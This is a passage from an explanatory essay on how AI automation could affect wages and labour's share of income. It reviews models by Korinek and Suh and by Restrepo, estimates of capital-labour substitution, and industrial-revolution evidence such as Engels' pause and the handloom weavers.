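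In Korinek and Suh's model, automation makes labour less scarce, while saving builds up capital and makes labour scarcer again. Suppose machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so that some tasks are always left. With their parameter values, their formulas give long-run wage growth of 2 per cent a year if that fraction is 1 per cent, and a maximum of 18 per cent if it is 9 per cent. If the fraction is 15 per cent, wages grow by only 6 per cent a year. If it is above 18 per cent, capital builds up too slowly to keep labour scarce, and the wage falls to what a unit of capital earns.

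The thresholds are rough, because they assume that a unit of capital in a fully automated economy produces 0.5 units of output a year. If it produced 0.3 units, wages would stop growing once machines took over more than 8 per cent of the remaining tasks each year.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, starting from a labour share of 66 per cent.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
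|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They grow at about 2% a year, roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

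With their starting values, "collapse" means a fall of nearly two thirds from the initial wage. The last scenario shows why the speed of takeoff matters for pay. Some tasks always remain for people, but machines take over the others before the economy has built enough capital to make labour scarce again, so workers face several years of very low pay. Someone who lost a job in year 2 would wait until year 9 for wages to start recovering. It is hard to predict which scenario is closest to reality, because published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*).

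The first two scenarios differ because they assume different distributions of task complexity. If the tasks people can do have no limit on their complexity, and enough of them are very complex, wages can rise for ever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it, and no amount of saving prevents wages from collapsing. Korinek and Suh justify a limit by noting that the human brain has finite computing capacity.

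Two additions to the model have opposite effects on wages. If output also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and its owners receive a tenth of output, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual. Within 25 years labour is no longer scarce, although hard tasks remain. If AI automates research, capital becomes more productive, and wages, which by then equal what capital earns, can rise again after collapsing. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to occur but do not combine them in a single model, so they do not establish which effect would be stronger.

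They also consider a government that slows automation to keep wages growing. In the 20-year scenario, it starts doing so after year 14, and wages keep rising instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost everything it could have produced.

In the version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in skill, machines overtake the least skilled first, and those workers' pay falls to what capital earns. A shrinking group of the most skilled may earn more and more, so the average wage could rise while most people's wages fall.

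The long tail of hard tasks may also protect workers less than it appears to. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that learn from data produced by economic activity. If tasks complement one another, automation raises demand for the tasks that people still do. This raises wages at first, but doing more of those tasks generates the data that machines need to learn them, and in the long run wages stagnate. Wages grow without limit in this model only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is high enough. Strong complementarity protects workers for a while in Korinek and Suh's model, but in this one it helps machines learn the tasks that people still do.

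### Whether capital has replaced labour so far

The large review that Trammell cites, *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), estimates that the long-run elasticity for the whole American economy is below one, between 0.45 and 0.87.

The true figure may be lower still. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. The less precise estimates tended to be larger, as one would expect if researchers were more likely to publish positive, statistically significant results. An imprecise estimate has to be large to be significant. Correcting for this bias lowers the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to the methods they consider best lowers it to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6.

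Gechert and colleagues prefer comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries, and favour studies that use data on the return on capital as well as wages, though these choices are open to dispute. Knoblach and colleagues attribute the variation in estimates mainly to differences in how researchers model technical change, but Gechert and colleagues found that these differences had little systematic effect. Both groups reject an elasticity of one and conclude that it is lower.

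Other evidence also suggests that capital does not yet replace labour easily. Trammell notes that, among countries with similarly advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors mostly try to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarcer input. If capital could already replace workers easily, it could sustain growth by itself, and each improvement in technology would permanently raise the growth rate. But growth in the leading economies has been fairly steady. According to Trammell and Korinek, the economist William Nordhaus looked for the accelerating growth and rising capital share that easy substitution would produce, and concluded that the evidence up to 2020 did not, on balance, show them.

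The economist Thomas Piketty took the opposite view in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, arguing that capital has long been a good substitute for labour. His evidence was that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century than before or since, and that capital's share of income fell then too. If capital and labour were complements, the share would have risen. Trammell replies that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. He also cites Matthew Rognlie, who excluded housing, allowed for depreciation and changing prices, and found that the amount of capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions. Piketty's evidence from two countries seems weak compared with so many other studies.

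None of this shows that AI will complement labour. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that an economy-wide elasticity combines too many kinds of capital to reveal much about AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) notes that a well-known American estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 covers only traditional capital. A century of data on traditional capital, such as lathes and office buildings, is a poor guide to software that can do the work of the people who use them.

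Direct estimates for AI are scarce and hard to interpret. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can replace researchers with compute. If the input is raw compute, the elasticity of substitution is about 2.6, which makes compute a strong substitute. If the input is the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest models, the elasticity is about zero, which means that experiments cannot replace researchers. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, but each of these experiments has become more expensive because the models are much bigger. The result therefore depends on how one measures capital, and both estimates cover only research inside AI companies.

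In the task model, capital and labour are complements while people are still needed for enough of the tasks, and perfect substitutes after that. An economist who measured the elasticity of substitution every year would find it below one until shortly before the change. Past estimates are therefore good evidence that labour has been scarce until now, but they cannot show how much further automation can go before labour stops being scarce.

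### The labour share at which wages peak

Automation usually lowers the labour share but raises output per worker, so the average wage can rise or fall. Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy where doubling both capital and labour doubles output, the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on the amount of capital per worker.

In the task model above, with 10 units of capital per worker, the wage is highest when the labour share is 46 per cent. With 100 units it is highest at about 28 per cent, because it takes more automation to use that much capital. A fall in the labour share therefore raises wages if the share is still above the level at which wages are highest, and lowers them if it is already below.

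Autor and Kausik test which case applies using data from the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and nine other European countries. They estimate that the labour share in all twelve is above the level at which wages would be highest, so more automation would raise average pay. In the United States, a 1 per cent fall in the labour share would go with a rise in wages of about 2.4 per cent. In the other eleven countries the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate held back wage growth by about 6 per cent.

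These estimates are less secure than the theorem. The formula behind them uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, in dollars or euros, so the result depends on the unit. Measuring American capital in thousands of dollars would make the same formula imply that a smaller labour share *lowers* wages. In the task model, one unit of capital does as much of a task as one unit of labour, but a dollar's worth of buildings and machinery has no natural equivalent in hours of work. The estimates therefore rest on an unstated assumption about how productive capital would be at newly automated tasks.

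The result also applies only when the labour share falls because of technology or, if the elasticity is above one, because capital has accumulated. Autor and Kausik note that if the share falls because firms have gained market power, wages fall too, since workers get a smaller part of output that has not grown.

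## What people would earn once machines can do every task

In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, a worker earns as much as a unit of capital under full automation. They assume for simplicity that one unit of capital replaces one worker at any task. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo lets the amount of capital needed to replace a worker vary by task. The capital in his model is compute, the number of calculations that all the economy's computers can perform in a given time, and he works out what people earn when compute is abundant.

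### AGI and abundant compute

The economy in Restrepo's model needs many kinds of work, from growing food to writing novels. People and computers can share any kind of work, and their contributions add up. If people write three reports and computers write five, the economy has eight. For each kind of work, α is the amount of compute needed to do as much as one person. If nobody knows how to make a computer do the work, α is infinite.

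His first premise is that AGI arrives, by which he means that α falls to a finite number for every kind of work and settles there. That number could still be very large. If replacing one surgeon took a whole data centre, hospitals would probably keep their surgeons and the data centre would be used for something else.

The second premise is that compute is finite at any given time but grows without bound. Restrepo bases this on the historical growth of computing and doesn't explain who pays for the chips.

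The AGI premise covers physical work, with the energy required counted as compute, and even work that seems to need a human touch. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and he doubts that people would insist on a human. If the human touch is worth something, extra compute has to make up for its absence, so α is higher but still finite. Including such work is the most debatable part of the premise, since some people may want a human therapist however good the AI is.

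### Bottleneck and supplementary work

A kind of work is a *bottleneck* if, whenever output grows without limit, either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it also grows without limit. Work is *supplementary* if output can grow without limit while both the amount of that work and the value of one more unit of it stay bounded. Restrepo suggests energy, food, science, logistics and national security as possible bottlenecks. His candidates for supplementary work include hospitality, crafts, customer support, the work of judges and academic economics. He says which work falls into each group will depend on what people want in the future.

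Restrepo defines a bottleneck more broadly than the word suggests. In Trammell's small model, where output is (√machines + √workers)², adding machines alone can increase output forever. Human work is still a bottleneck under Restrepo's definition, because its value rises without limit as machines multiply. The same is true of every kind of work in any model with a constant, finite elasticity of substitution. Work counts as supplementary only if the value of an extra unit levels off as the economy grows richer.

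### Why computers end up doing all bottleneck work

The proof starts by showing that output grows without limit. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, which means that doubling all inputs doubles output. Spreading compute evenly over every kind of work would therefore make output grow in proportion to compute, and the best allocation must do at least as well.

Suppose that only people kept doing some bottleneck work, such as running the power grid. The size of the population limits how much of it they can do, so by the definition its value must grow without limit. But the value of the compute needed to do the same work does not grow, because α is finite and each unit of compute becomes no more valuable as compute gets more plentiful. Eventually an extra hour of running the grid is worth more than anything else that compute could produce, and computers start doing it.

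People may keep doing bottleneck work alongside computers, but the two cannot permanently split the tasks between them. In *We Wont Be Missed*, a set of conference slides, Restrepo imagines AI making all the bread and people making all the wine. The supply of bread would grow with compute while the supply of wine stayed fixed, so it would soon be worth using AI to make some of the wine.

Supplementary work can stay with people permanently. Suppose an extra waiter adds $100 a day to output however large the economy becomes, while the compute that could replace the waiter would produce $300 a day elsewhere. The restaurant keeps the waiter, who earns $100. If the wage went above $300, the restaurant would switch to compute. In all the work that AI does not do, pay likewise cannot exceed what the compute needed to replace the worker could produce elsewhere.

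### Why wages depend on the cost of compute

Once computers do part of every kind of work, a worker is worth the compute that he or she saves. If a job takes four units of compute and a person does it instead, those four units can go elsewhere, and the economy produces exactly what it would with four more units of compute and no worker. Adding up all the workers in this way gives Restrepo's main result. If all work is a bottleneck, output approaches

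Output = A × (compute + compute equivalent of all workers),

where A is what one more unit of compute produces. A person's compute equivalent is α for the hardest work that person can do, hardest in the sense of needing the most compute. Competition sets the wage at A times this amount, since compute would be cheaper than a worker who asked for more. Supplementary work that stays with people adds a bounded amount to output.

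Suppose output requires both packing and planning, and equals √(packing × planning). One unit of compute packs as much as a person, but it takes four units to plan as much as a person. There is one worker, who can do either.

With no compute, the worker spends half the time on each task, and both output and the wage are 0.5. With plenty of compute, the worker plans full time and counts as four units of compute. Output is highest when half of total resources go to each task, which makes output a quarter of the total, so A is 0.25 and the wage is 4 × 0.25 = 1. If there are 100 units of compute, output is 26 and the worker receives 4 per cent of it. If there are 10,000, output is 2,501 and the wage is still 1.

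Extra compute doesn't raise the worker's wage at this stage because total output is now the sum of what the computers and the worker produce. Before anyone knew how to automate planning, their contributions multiplied. Computers did the packing and the person did the planning. Output was the square root of compute, and the worker received half of that output, so quadrupling the number of computers doubled the wage.

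The wage in this example depends on how hard planning is for computers compared with packing. If better software halved the compute needed for both tasks, the worker would save half as much compute, but each unit of compute would produce twice as much, so the wage would not change. If it halved only the compute needed for planning, the wage would fall from 1 to about 0.7. People whose skills are unusually hard for computers to copy would therefore earn the most, even after computers had copied them.

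Restrepo also considers an economy in which computers do the scientific research. Ideas get harder to find as knowledge advances, and a parameter β measures how quickly. If β is 2 and compute grows by 20 per cent a year, technology improves by 10 per cent a year and output grows by 30 per cent. Output growth does not explode unless compute also grows explosively.

Workers would do better under this extension than Restrepo's conclusions suggest. In his equation, better technology multiplies what both workers and computers contribute to output, so wages would also grow by 10 per cent a year. The labour share would still shrink towards zero, because output grows faster than wages. A worker's wage still cannot exceed the value of what the compute needed to replace them can produce, but that value keeps rising.

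### How small the labour share could become

The labour share cannot exceed the workers' compute equivalent divided by the sum of that equivalent and the economy's actual compute. As actual compute grows without bound, this upper limit approaches zero.

Restrepo roughly equates a person with the processing power of a human brain, which is estimated at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. Eight billion people would then be equivalent to between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷ operations a second. For the long-run limit of computing he cites a figure of 10⁵⁴, from Bostrom's work on the far future. At that limit, people would earn less than one part in 10²⁶ of all income, even with the highest estimate for the brain. Labour's share would already have fallen to 1 per cent once computers had about a hundred times the processing power of all human brains.

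The world's computers are still a long way from that. Restrepo puts their present capacity at 10²¹ operations a second, but more recent estimates are higher. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for AI, so 20 million would perform about 2 × 10²², twenty times Restrepo's figure.

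That is between one 400th and one 400,000th of his estimate for the whole human population. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it would match all human brains combined in about 6 to 14 years and exceed them a hundredfold some five years later. Labour's share of income could be tiny by then only if AGI had also arrived and computers had taken over all bottleneck work.

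It is also questionable to use the brain to estimate how much compute is needed to replace a person. The amount depends on the software and could be far more than the brain uses, or far less, as it is for arithmetic. At the current rate of growth, a thousandfold error in α would shift the dates by about seven years. That would matter a great deal to people working now, but it would not change Restrepo's long-run result.

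### Two paths to full automation

How wages reach this level depends on what holds automation back. Restrepo works out two extreme cases. In one, compute is scarce, so firms that know how to automate a task wait until they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. In the other, compute is plentiful, and firms automate each task as soon as someone discovers how.

The table applies both cases to the packing and planning example. The algorithms for both tasks exist from the start in the case where compute is scarce, but where algorithms are the limit, the planning algorithm becomes available only when the economy has 100 units of compute.

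| Units of compute | Wage if compute is scarce | Labour share | Wage if algorithms are the limit | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 16 | 1 | 20% | 2 | 50% |
| 100, just before the planning algorithm | 1 | 4% | 5 | 50% |
| 100, just after it | 1 | 4% | 1 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.04% | 1 | 0.04% |

When compute is scarce, computers take over packing first, because it needs less compute, and the worker gradually moves into planning. The wage then rises until it equals the cost of the compute that could do the planning, and stays there. Restrepo finds that in an economy with many skills, a worker's pay can fall for a while as computers take over one task, then recover once the worker has moved to harder ones. These changes are continuous, and total wages rise throughout. The result relies on the assumption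 that more of one kind of work makes the other kinds more valuable.

When algorithms are the limit, the wage rises while only the worker can plan. When the planning algorithm arrives, the wage immediately drops from 5 to 1, although output jumps from 10 to 26. Earlier automation may raise or lower a worker's pay, but Restrepo proves that automating the last task a worker can do always cuts it, because the worker has no other task to move to. The worker loses the whole premium for a scarce skill, which grows the longer the algorithm takes to arrive. If the algorithm had arrived at 10,000 units of compute, the wage would have fallen from 50 to 1.

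In *We Won't Be Missed*, an earlier draft of the paper, Restrepo (2025) describes this premium as largely a matter of luck. Some people would become very well paid because AI companies happened to automate their occupation last, and they would know that the money could stop at any time. A sensible worker would save most of it. A young person choosing a career would have a harder problem, because the best-paid occupations would be the ones where pay could fall the most.

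These two paths differ in what limits automation, which is a separate question from how fast takeoff is. If AI learned one new occupation a year for forty years while compute was plentiful, takeoff would be slow by most definitions, but pay would fall suddenly in each occupation in turn. A fast takeoff could also run into a shortage of chips. If a company discovered in a single month how to automate everything, firms would have to ration their compute, and wages would change continuously as more chips arrived. Those changes could still be quick. At the present growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, compute in the example would grow from 1 unit to 4 in about eighteen months, and the worker's pay would then stop rising.

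Compute seems scarce at present. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. In his slides, Restrepo suggests that a few very valuable uses, such as science, might absorb so much compute that AI stays out of the rest of the economy for some time, which would make the transition smoother. But a chip shortage makes no difference to workers in an occupation that AI cannot yet do at any price. It would only soften the effect on them once a new algorithm made it possible to automate their work.

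In their *Discussion* of the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) expect compute to hold back the automation of some tasks and algorithms to hold back others. They cite Maja Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied tasks that computer-vision systems could already do and estimated that people would remain cheaper for many of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The workers who do those tasks are on the gentler path, because the technology exists but costs too much.

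### Why total wages cannot fall below their pre-AGI level

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their pre-AGI level during or after the transition. In the proof, he imagines sending a small, representative group of workers, say 1 per cent, to a zone without AGI, where they produce things in the old way.

With constant returns to scale, the 1 per cent of workers who are in the zone produce 1 per cent of what everyone produced before AGI. All income went to labour in the old economy, so this equals 1 per cent of the old total wages. The main economy loses these workers' marginal product, which is 1 per cent of the new total wages. Output in a competitive economy is already as high as it can be, so the zone cannot produce more than the main economy loses. The new total wages must therefore be at least as high as the old.

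The proof depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs. If production also requires land, the zone has to take some from the AGI economy. The AGI economy then loses more than the workers' wages, and the conclusion no longer follows. Restrepo acknowledges this, but replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the combined income from labour and land would still not fall. Wages alone could still fall, however, which would hurt workers who own no land.

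The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because "before AGI" in the proof means an economy that has no compute and cannot automate anything. In the example, the wage in that economy is 0.5, so a fall from 5 to 1 is consistent with the theorem, even though the worker loses four fifths of their pay.

Thompson and colleagues make a similar criticism. They accept that wages rise in the model when an economy goes from no automation to complete automation, but they think it is unclear whether workers would gain from a move from *today's* partial automation to full automation. They cite research by David Autor and Thompson that found wages fell when machines took over the most expert parts of people's jobs.

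Repeating the proof with today's economy as the starting point would not protect workers in the same way. The people in the zone would need their share of today's computers and other machines, which the main economy would have to give up. The proof would then show only that wages plus the income from that equipment cannot fall. In the example, this sum rises from 10 to 26 when the planning algorithm arrives, but the owners of the compute receive the whole gain and most of the old wage.

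A guarantee about total wages also does not protect any particular person. The proof assumes that people receive their marginal product, but Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to change how income is divided, which could leave wages lower than the model predicts.

### What the discussants dispute

Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute can replace people in everything. Spectators watch athletes because the athletes are human beings who struggle and sometimes win, and it is hard to imagine how much compute would be equivalent.

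They also show that Restrepo hardly needs such a strong premise. In their example economy, every task is supplementary, and expanding any one of them is enough to make output grow for ever. They therefore propose a weaker definition of AGI, which requires only that computers can do some set of tasks sufficient for unlimited growth. The weaker definition also makes the displacement argument easier to defend. Its first premise is that machines will do every job as well as a person, but the economy could outgrow its workers' contribution even if people still did some tasks, provided the value of those tasks stayed bounded.

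Restrepo does not seem to have published a separate reply to the discussion, but his slides address the example of sport. He argues that athletes and artists would have to compete with entertainment made by AI, and that work valued for cultural reasons is unlikely to be a bottleneck. He says that Tom Brady, the American football star, would have been poor in Colombia, and that even if everyone came to see some art form as infinitely valuable, it would provide rising wages for only a few people. This seems right for stars, whose work millions can watch at once, but less clearly right for nurses or music teachers.

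These proofs depend heavily on the assumption of constant returns to scale, which Thompson and colleagues question on two grounds. First, output may depend on scarce materials such as rare earth minerals, which compute cannot create. Second, the model's "output" includes both the quantity of goods and how satisfied people are with what they buy. As people get richer, they shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment instead of simply buying more of everything. They have enough of some things, and they want others only because their neighbours lack them. If rich people spent a growing share of their income on services provided by humans, the labour share need not disappear.

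Thompson and colleagues also question the premise that compute will keep growing without bound. Much of its past growth came from better chips, but chip improvement has slowed. The performance of ordinary microprocessors improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. The graphics chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms have helped more. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, but they also have theoretical limits. Once neither chips nor algorithms can improve further, more compute requires proportionally more money.

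Growth in AI computing capacity shows signs of slowing, but not yet of reaching a limit. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount of new capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At the newer rate, that quarterly amount still doubles about every nine months.

Restrepo's model leaves out the cost of building compute, which affects whether growth could continue without cheaper chips. In his end state, each unit of compute produces a fixed amount of output a year. If a unit produces more over its lifetime than it costs to replace, its owners can reinvest the surplus and the stock can keep growing, even if chips never improve. If it produces less, building more loses money and the stock stops growing. Thompson and colleagues consider it possible that growth would stop in this way, and urge economists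 to model the supply of compute explicitly. People would then keep a labour share above zero, but it might be very small, since compute could stop growing long after it had overtaken the human brain.

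## What the industrial revolution does and does not show

People who doubt that AI will displace workers often point to the industrial revolution, the change to machine production that began in Britain in the late eighteenth century. Machines took over much of the physical work that people had done, yet those workers' descendants are far richer and mostly have jobs. These optimists expect machines that think to have the same effect. Pessimists reply that people prospered only because the new machines needed human minds to run them, so machines that think could have the opposite effect.

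### Muscles, fingers and minds

The pessimistic reading depends on which human abilities gained value and which lost it. DeLong's *What would "peak human" look like?* traces the declining value of muscles and fingers back to the horse and the potter's wheel, and argues that the extra demand for brains to guide the machines always more than offset the decline. If computers can replace brains too, DeLong thinks people will be left with their smiles and whatever brainwork nobody has yet computerised. His one hope is that machines will cut the price of goods faster than they cut the value of an ordinary worker's labour.

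Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, take a more hopeful view, based on how earlier fears of machines turned out. In 1772 Thomas Mortimer wrote that he never wished to see machines such as sawmills, because they would "exclude the labour of thousands of the human race". Five years earlier, the economist James Steuart had argued that machines would put people out of work only if they were introduced very suddenly, and then only temporarily. Mokyr and colleagues think the evidence supports Steuart. Some trades disappeared, but machines did not cause mass unemployment, and the trouble with the factories was bad work rather than a shortage of it.

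Mokyr and colleagues explain that early machines could replace only a limited number of human activities. Factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and new products created industries that nobody had foreseen. This explanation supports the pessimists as much as the optimists, because it depends on a limit that AI may remove. Mokyr and colleagues acknowledge this and call it "frighteningly plausible" that this time will be different, but they point out that people have said so too early before. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a forecast that within thirty years 2 per cent of the world's workers could produce all the goods anyone demanded, and nothing of the kind had happened by 2025. DeLong objects that the paper's general economic reasons for optimism would once have implied lasting work for horses too.

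### How far wages fell behind output

Machines made later generations richer, but the first generations waited a long time to benefit. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares British output per worker with the real wage, which is pay adjusted for changes in prices.

| Period | Growth in output per worker, per year | Growth in the average real wage, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
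| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

By Allen's figures, real wages grew by only 12 per cent in the sixty years to 1840, while the average worker's output grew by 46 per cent. Someone who started work in 1800 could have worked for thirty years in a growing economy without seeing average pay rise. Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the poverty of English workers. He estimates that labour's share of income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, while the rate of profit doubled. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose by 123 per cent, faster than output per worker, which rose by 90 per cent.

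Other economic historians dispute these figures. Gregory Clark, the most optimistic, estimates that real wages rose by 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840, enough to keep up with output. Allen replies that even Clark's price index shows a pause in wage growth, though a milder one. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, combines Allen's wage series with newer estimates of output and finds that output per worker rose by 44 per cent between 1770 and 1840, while real wages rose by 27 per cent. Wages still lagged, but by much less than in Allen's comparison.

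Crafts also doubts that labour's share of income fell much, because workers did not buy the same mix of goods that Britain produced. The price of cotton cloth was falling fast, but workers spent only a small part of their wages on clothing. If a mill owner paid the same money wage while the price of cloth halved, that wage was worth twice as much cloth but bought hardly any more food. Labour's share depends on wages measured against the price of what workers produce, and on that measure wages rose by 40 per cent between 1770 and 1840, almost as much as output per worker. Crafts calculates that labour's share fell from 61 per cent in 1770 to 56 per cent in 1800 and was back at 59 per cent by 1840. The share going to profits did grow much larger, but the gain came from landlords, whose share fell from 22 per cent in 1770 to 8.5 per cent in 1860.

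Crafts seems to be right about the labour share. Even Allen's later estimates, which Crafts reports, put it at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846. The slow growth in living standards is harder to dismiss. In Crafts's figures, what workers could buy with their pay rose by less than 5 per cent between 1800 and 1830. Clark's figures show more growth, but little of it until well into the 1810s.

Crafts also finds that productivity grew slowly. Output per worker rose by only 16 per cent in the fifty years to 1820. Steam engines added about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and had their greatest effect between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt's patent. By then wages were rising quickly. Steam power therefore cannot have caused the stagnation of the early 1800s, and those decades are a poor guide to what happens when machines raise output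 fast.

### The handloom weavers

Some workers did far worse than the average. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe the handloom weavers, who made cotton cloth at home. Automation at first made these weavers prosperous. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had reduced this to 300 hours. The cheap yarn still had to be woven by hand, so demand for weavers soared, and many former spinners took up the trade. Crafts cites a rise in a weaver's weekly pay from 75 old pence (240 to the pound) in 1770 to 276 in 1805, followed by a fall back to 75 by 1830.

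The table shows what happened in the cotton industry after the peak.

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly pay, in old pence | 240 | 99 |
| Number of cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly pay, in old pence | 121 | 124 |

A parliamentary committee calculated that a handloom weaver's weekly earnings could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Few weavers could find better work. Factories employed only about 11,000 people to weave in 1820, and many of the new machine jobs went to women and children, who cost less. Pay in mining, building and farming rose little faster than prices. Some weavers also preferred poverty at home to the discipline of a factory, where they could no longer choose their own hours. By 1850, according to Crafts,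 only 43,000 handloom weavers were left.

Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers helped change David Ricardo's mind. In 1819 he told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main work conceding that machinery could harm workers. In a letter that year he wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, there would be no demand for labour.

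The power loom probably does not fully explain the weavers' decline. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, and in the first decade of the century they were hardly faster than handlooms. Yet by 1820 weavers' pay had more than halved, while their number had grown by 56,000. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so people probably crowded into the trade and lowered its pay before machines took over most of the work. Workers displaced by AI might likewise crowd into the occupations that are easiest to enter and lower pay there.

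The weavers' pay also followed the pattern in Korinek and Suh's model, where wages are highest shortly before they collapse. Automating spinning made weaving more valuable, which in turn made a machine that could weave more valuable. A weaver in 1805 looking back over the previous thirty years would have had good reason to teach his children the trade.

### When production stopped depending on land

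A less familiar comparison is between labour today and land before the industrial revolution. Land supplied food for people, feed for draught animals and wood for fuel. The amount of land was fixed, so a larger population meant less land per worker and lower pay.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, measure how strong this limit was in England between 1250 and 1870. Plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown, the same number of people would have earned more. They conclude that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and by 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860.

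Five per cent a decade is surprisingly little for the industrial revolution. In the simplest version of Bouscasse and colleagues' model, which leaves out capital and keeps the importance of land constant, productivity after 1810 grows by 19 per cent a decade. The full model gives a lower figure because they attribute much of that growth to capital and the falling importance of land instead.

They infer that land mattered less from what happened to rents. In their model, output is

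Y = A × land^α × capital^β × labour^(1 − α − β),

where A stands for productivity and competition gives landowners a fraction α of all income. If α had stayed the same, total rents would have grown as fast as output. Crafts's figures show roughly what happened instead. British output grew about 4.6-fold between 1770 and 1860, but because landlords' share of it fell from 22 to 8.5 per cent, total rents grew only about 1.8-fold. In the model, rents can lag this far behind output only if α falls.

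Bouscasse and colleagues think the main cause was the steam engine, which ran on coal instead of food, animal feed or wood. Energy consumption in England and Wales rose from 169 petajoules in 1700 to 1,835 in 1850. Coal's share rose from half to 92 per cent, while energy from all other sources grew only from 85 to 146 petajoules. Crafts's evidence that steam engines contributed so little before 1830 suggests that coal at first mattered more as a heating fuel, in place of firewood. Imports may also have held rents down. Britain imported about eleven times as much raw cotton in the early 1830s as in the early 1790s, all grown on land abroad.

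These findings concern England before 1870. *Explosive growth from substitution*, a forum essay that builds on them, makes the comparison with labour. It claims that the shift away from land would have been enough to produce the acceleration in growth, even without any other gain in productivity. That goes further than Bouscasse and colleagues, who find that productivity growth also sped up. The essay then suggests that labour could now be in the position land was in then. It is the input whose supply hardly responds to demand, and AI, like coal, might let production grow without it.

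According to the essay, this depends on whether AI services can become most of the economy, and on whether AI and its supply chain can run with very little labour. That chain includes chip factories, power stations and data centre construction. As long as these need many workers, growth in AI raises the demand for labour. The essay says that nobody has seriously measured how much labour the whole chain uses. It also concedes that the labour share has not fallen much in the 2020s, and that human labour has far more varied uses than farmland had.

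So labour is not yet in the position that land held in 1800, though it might be later. Even then, the comparison would be little guide to the speed of an AI takeoff. Growth in British output rose from 1.2 per cent a year in the late eighteenth century to 2.3 per cent in the mid-nineteenth, which is "explosive" only by the standards of earlier centuries. Landowners did not become poor, because their rents kept rising while their share of income shrank, as happens to workers' wages in Trammell's small model. But landlords were a small, wealthy class who could live well on a shrinking share, whereas most people have little income apart from their wages.

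### Two centuries of patents and occupations

DeLong's claim that machines first helped minds and then began to replace them can be checked against employment records. In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025) compare the inventions of each period since 1850 with the work Americans did at the time, then look at which occupations grew.

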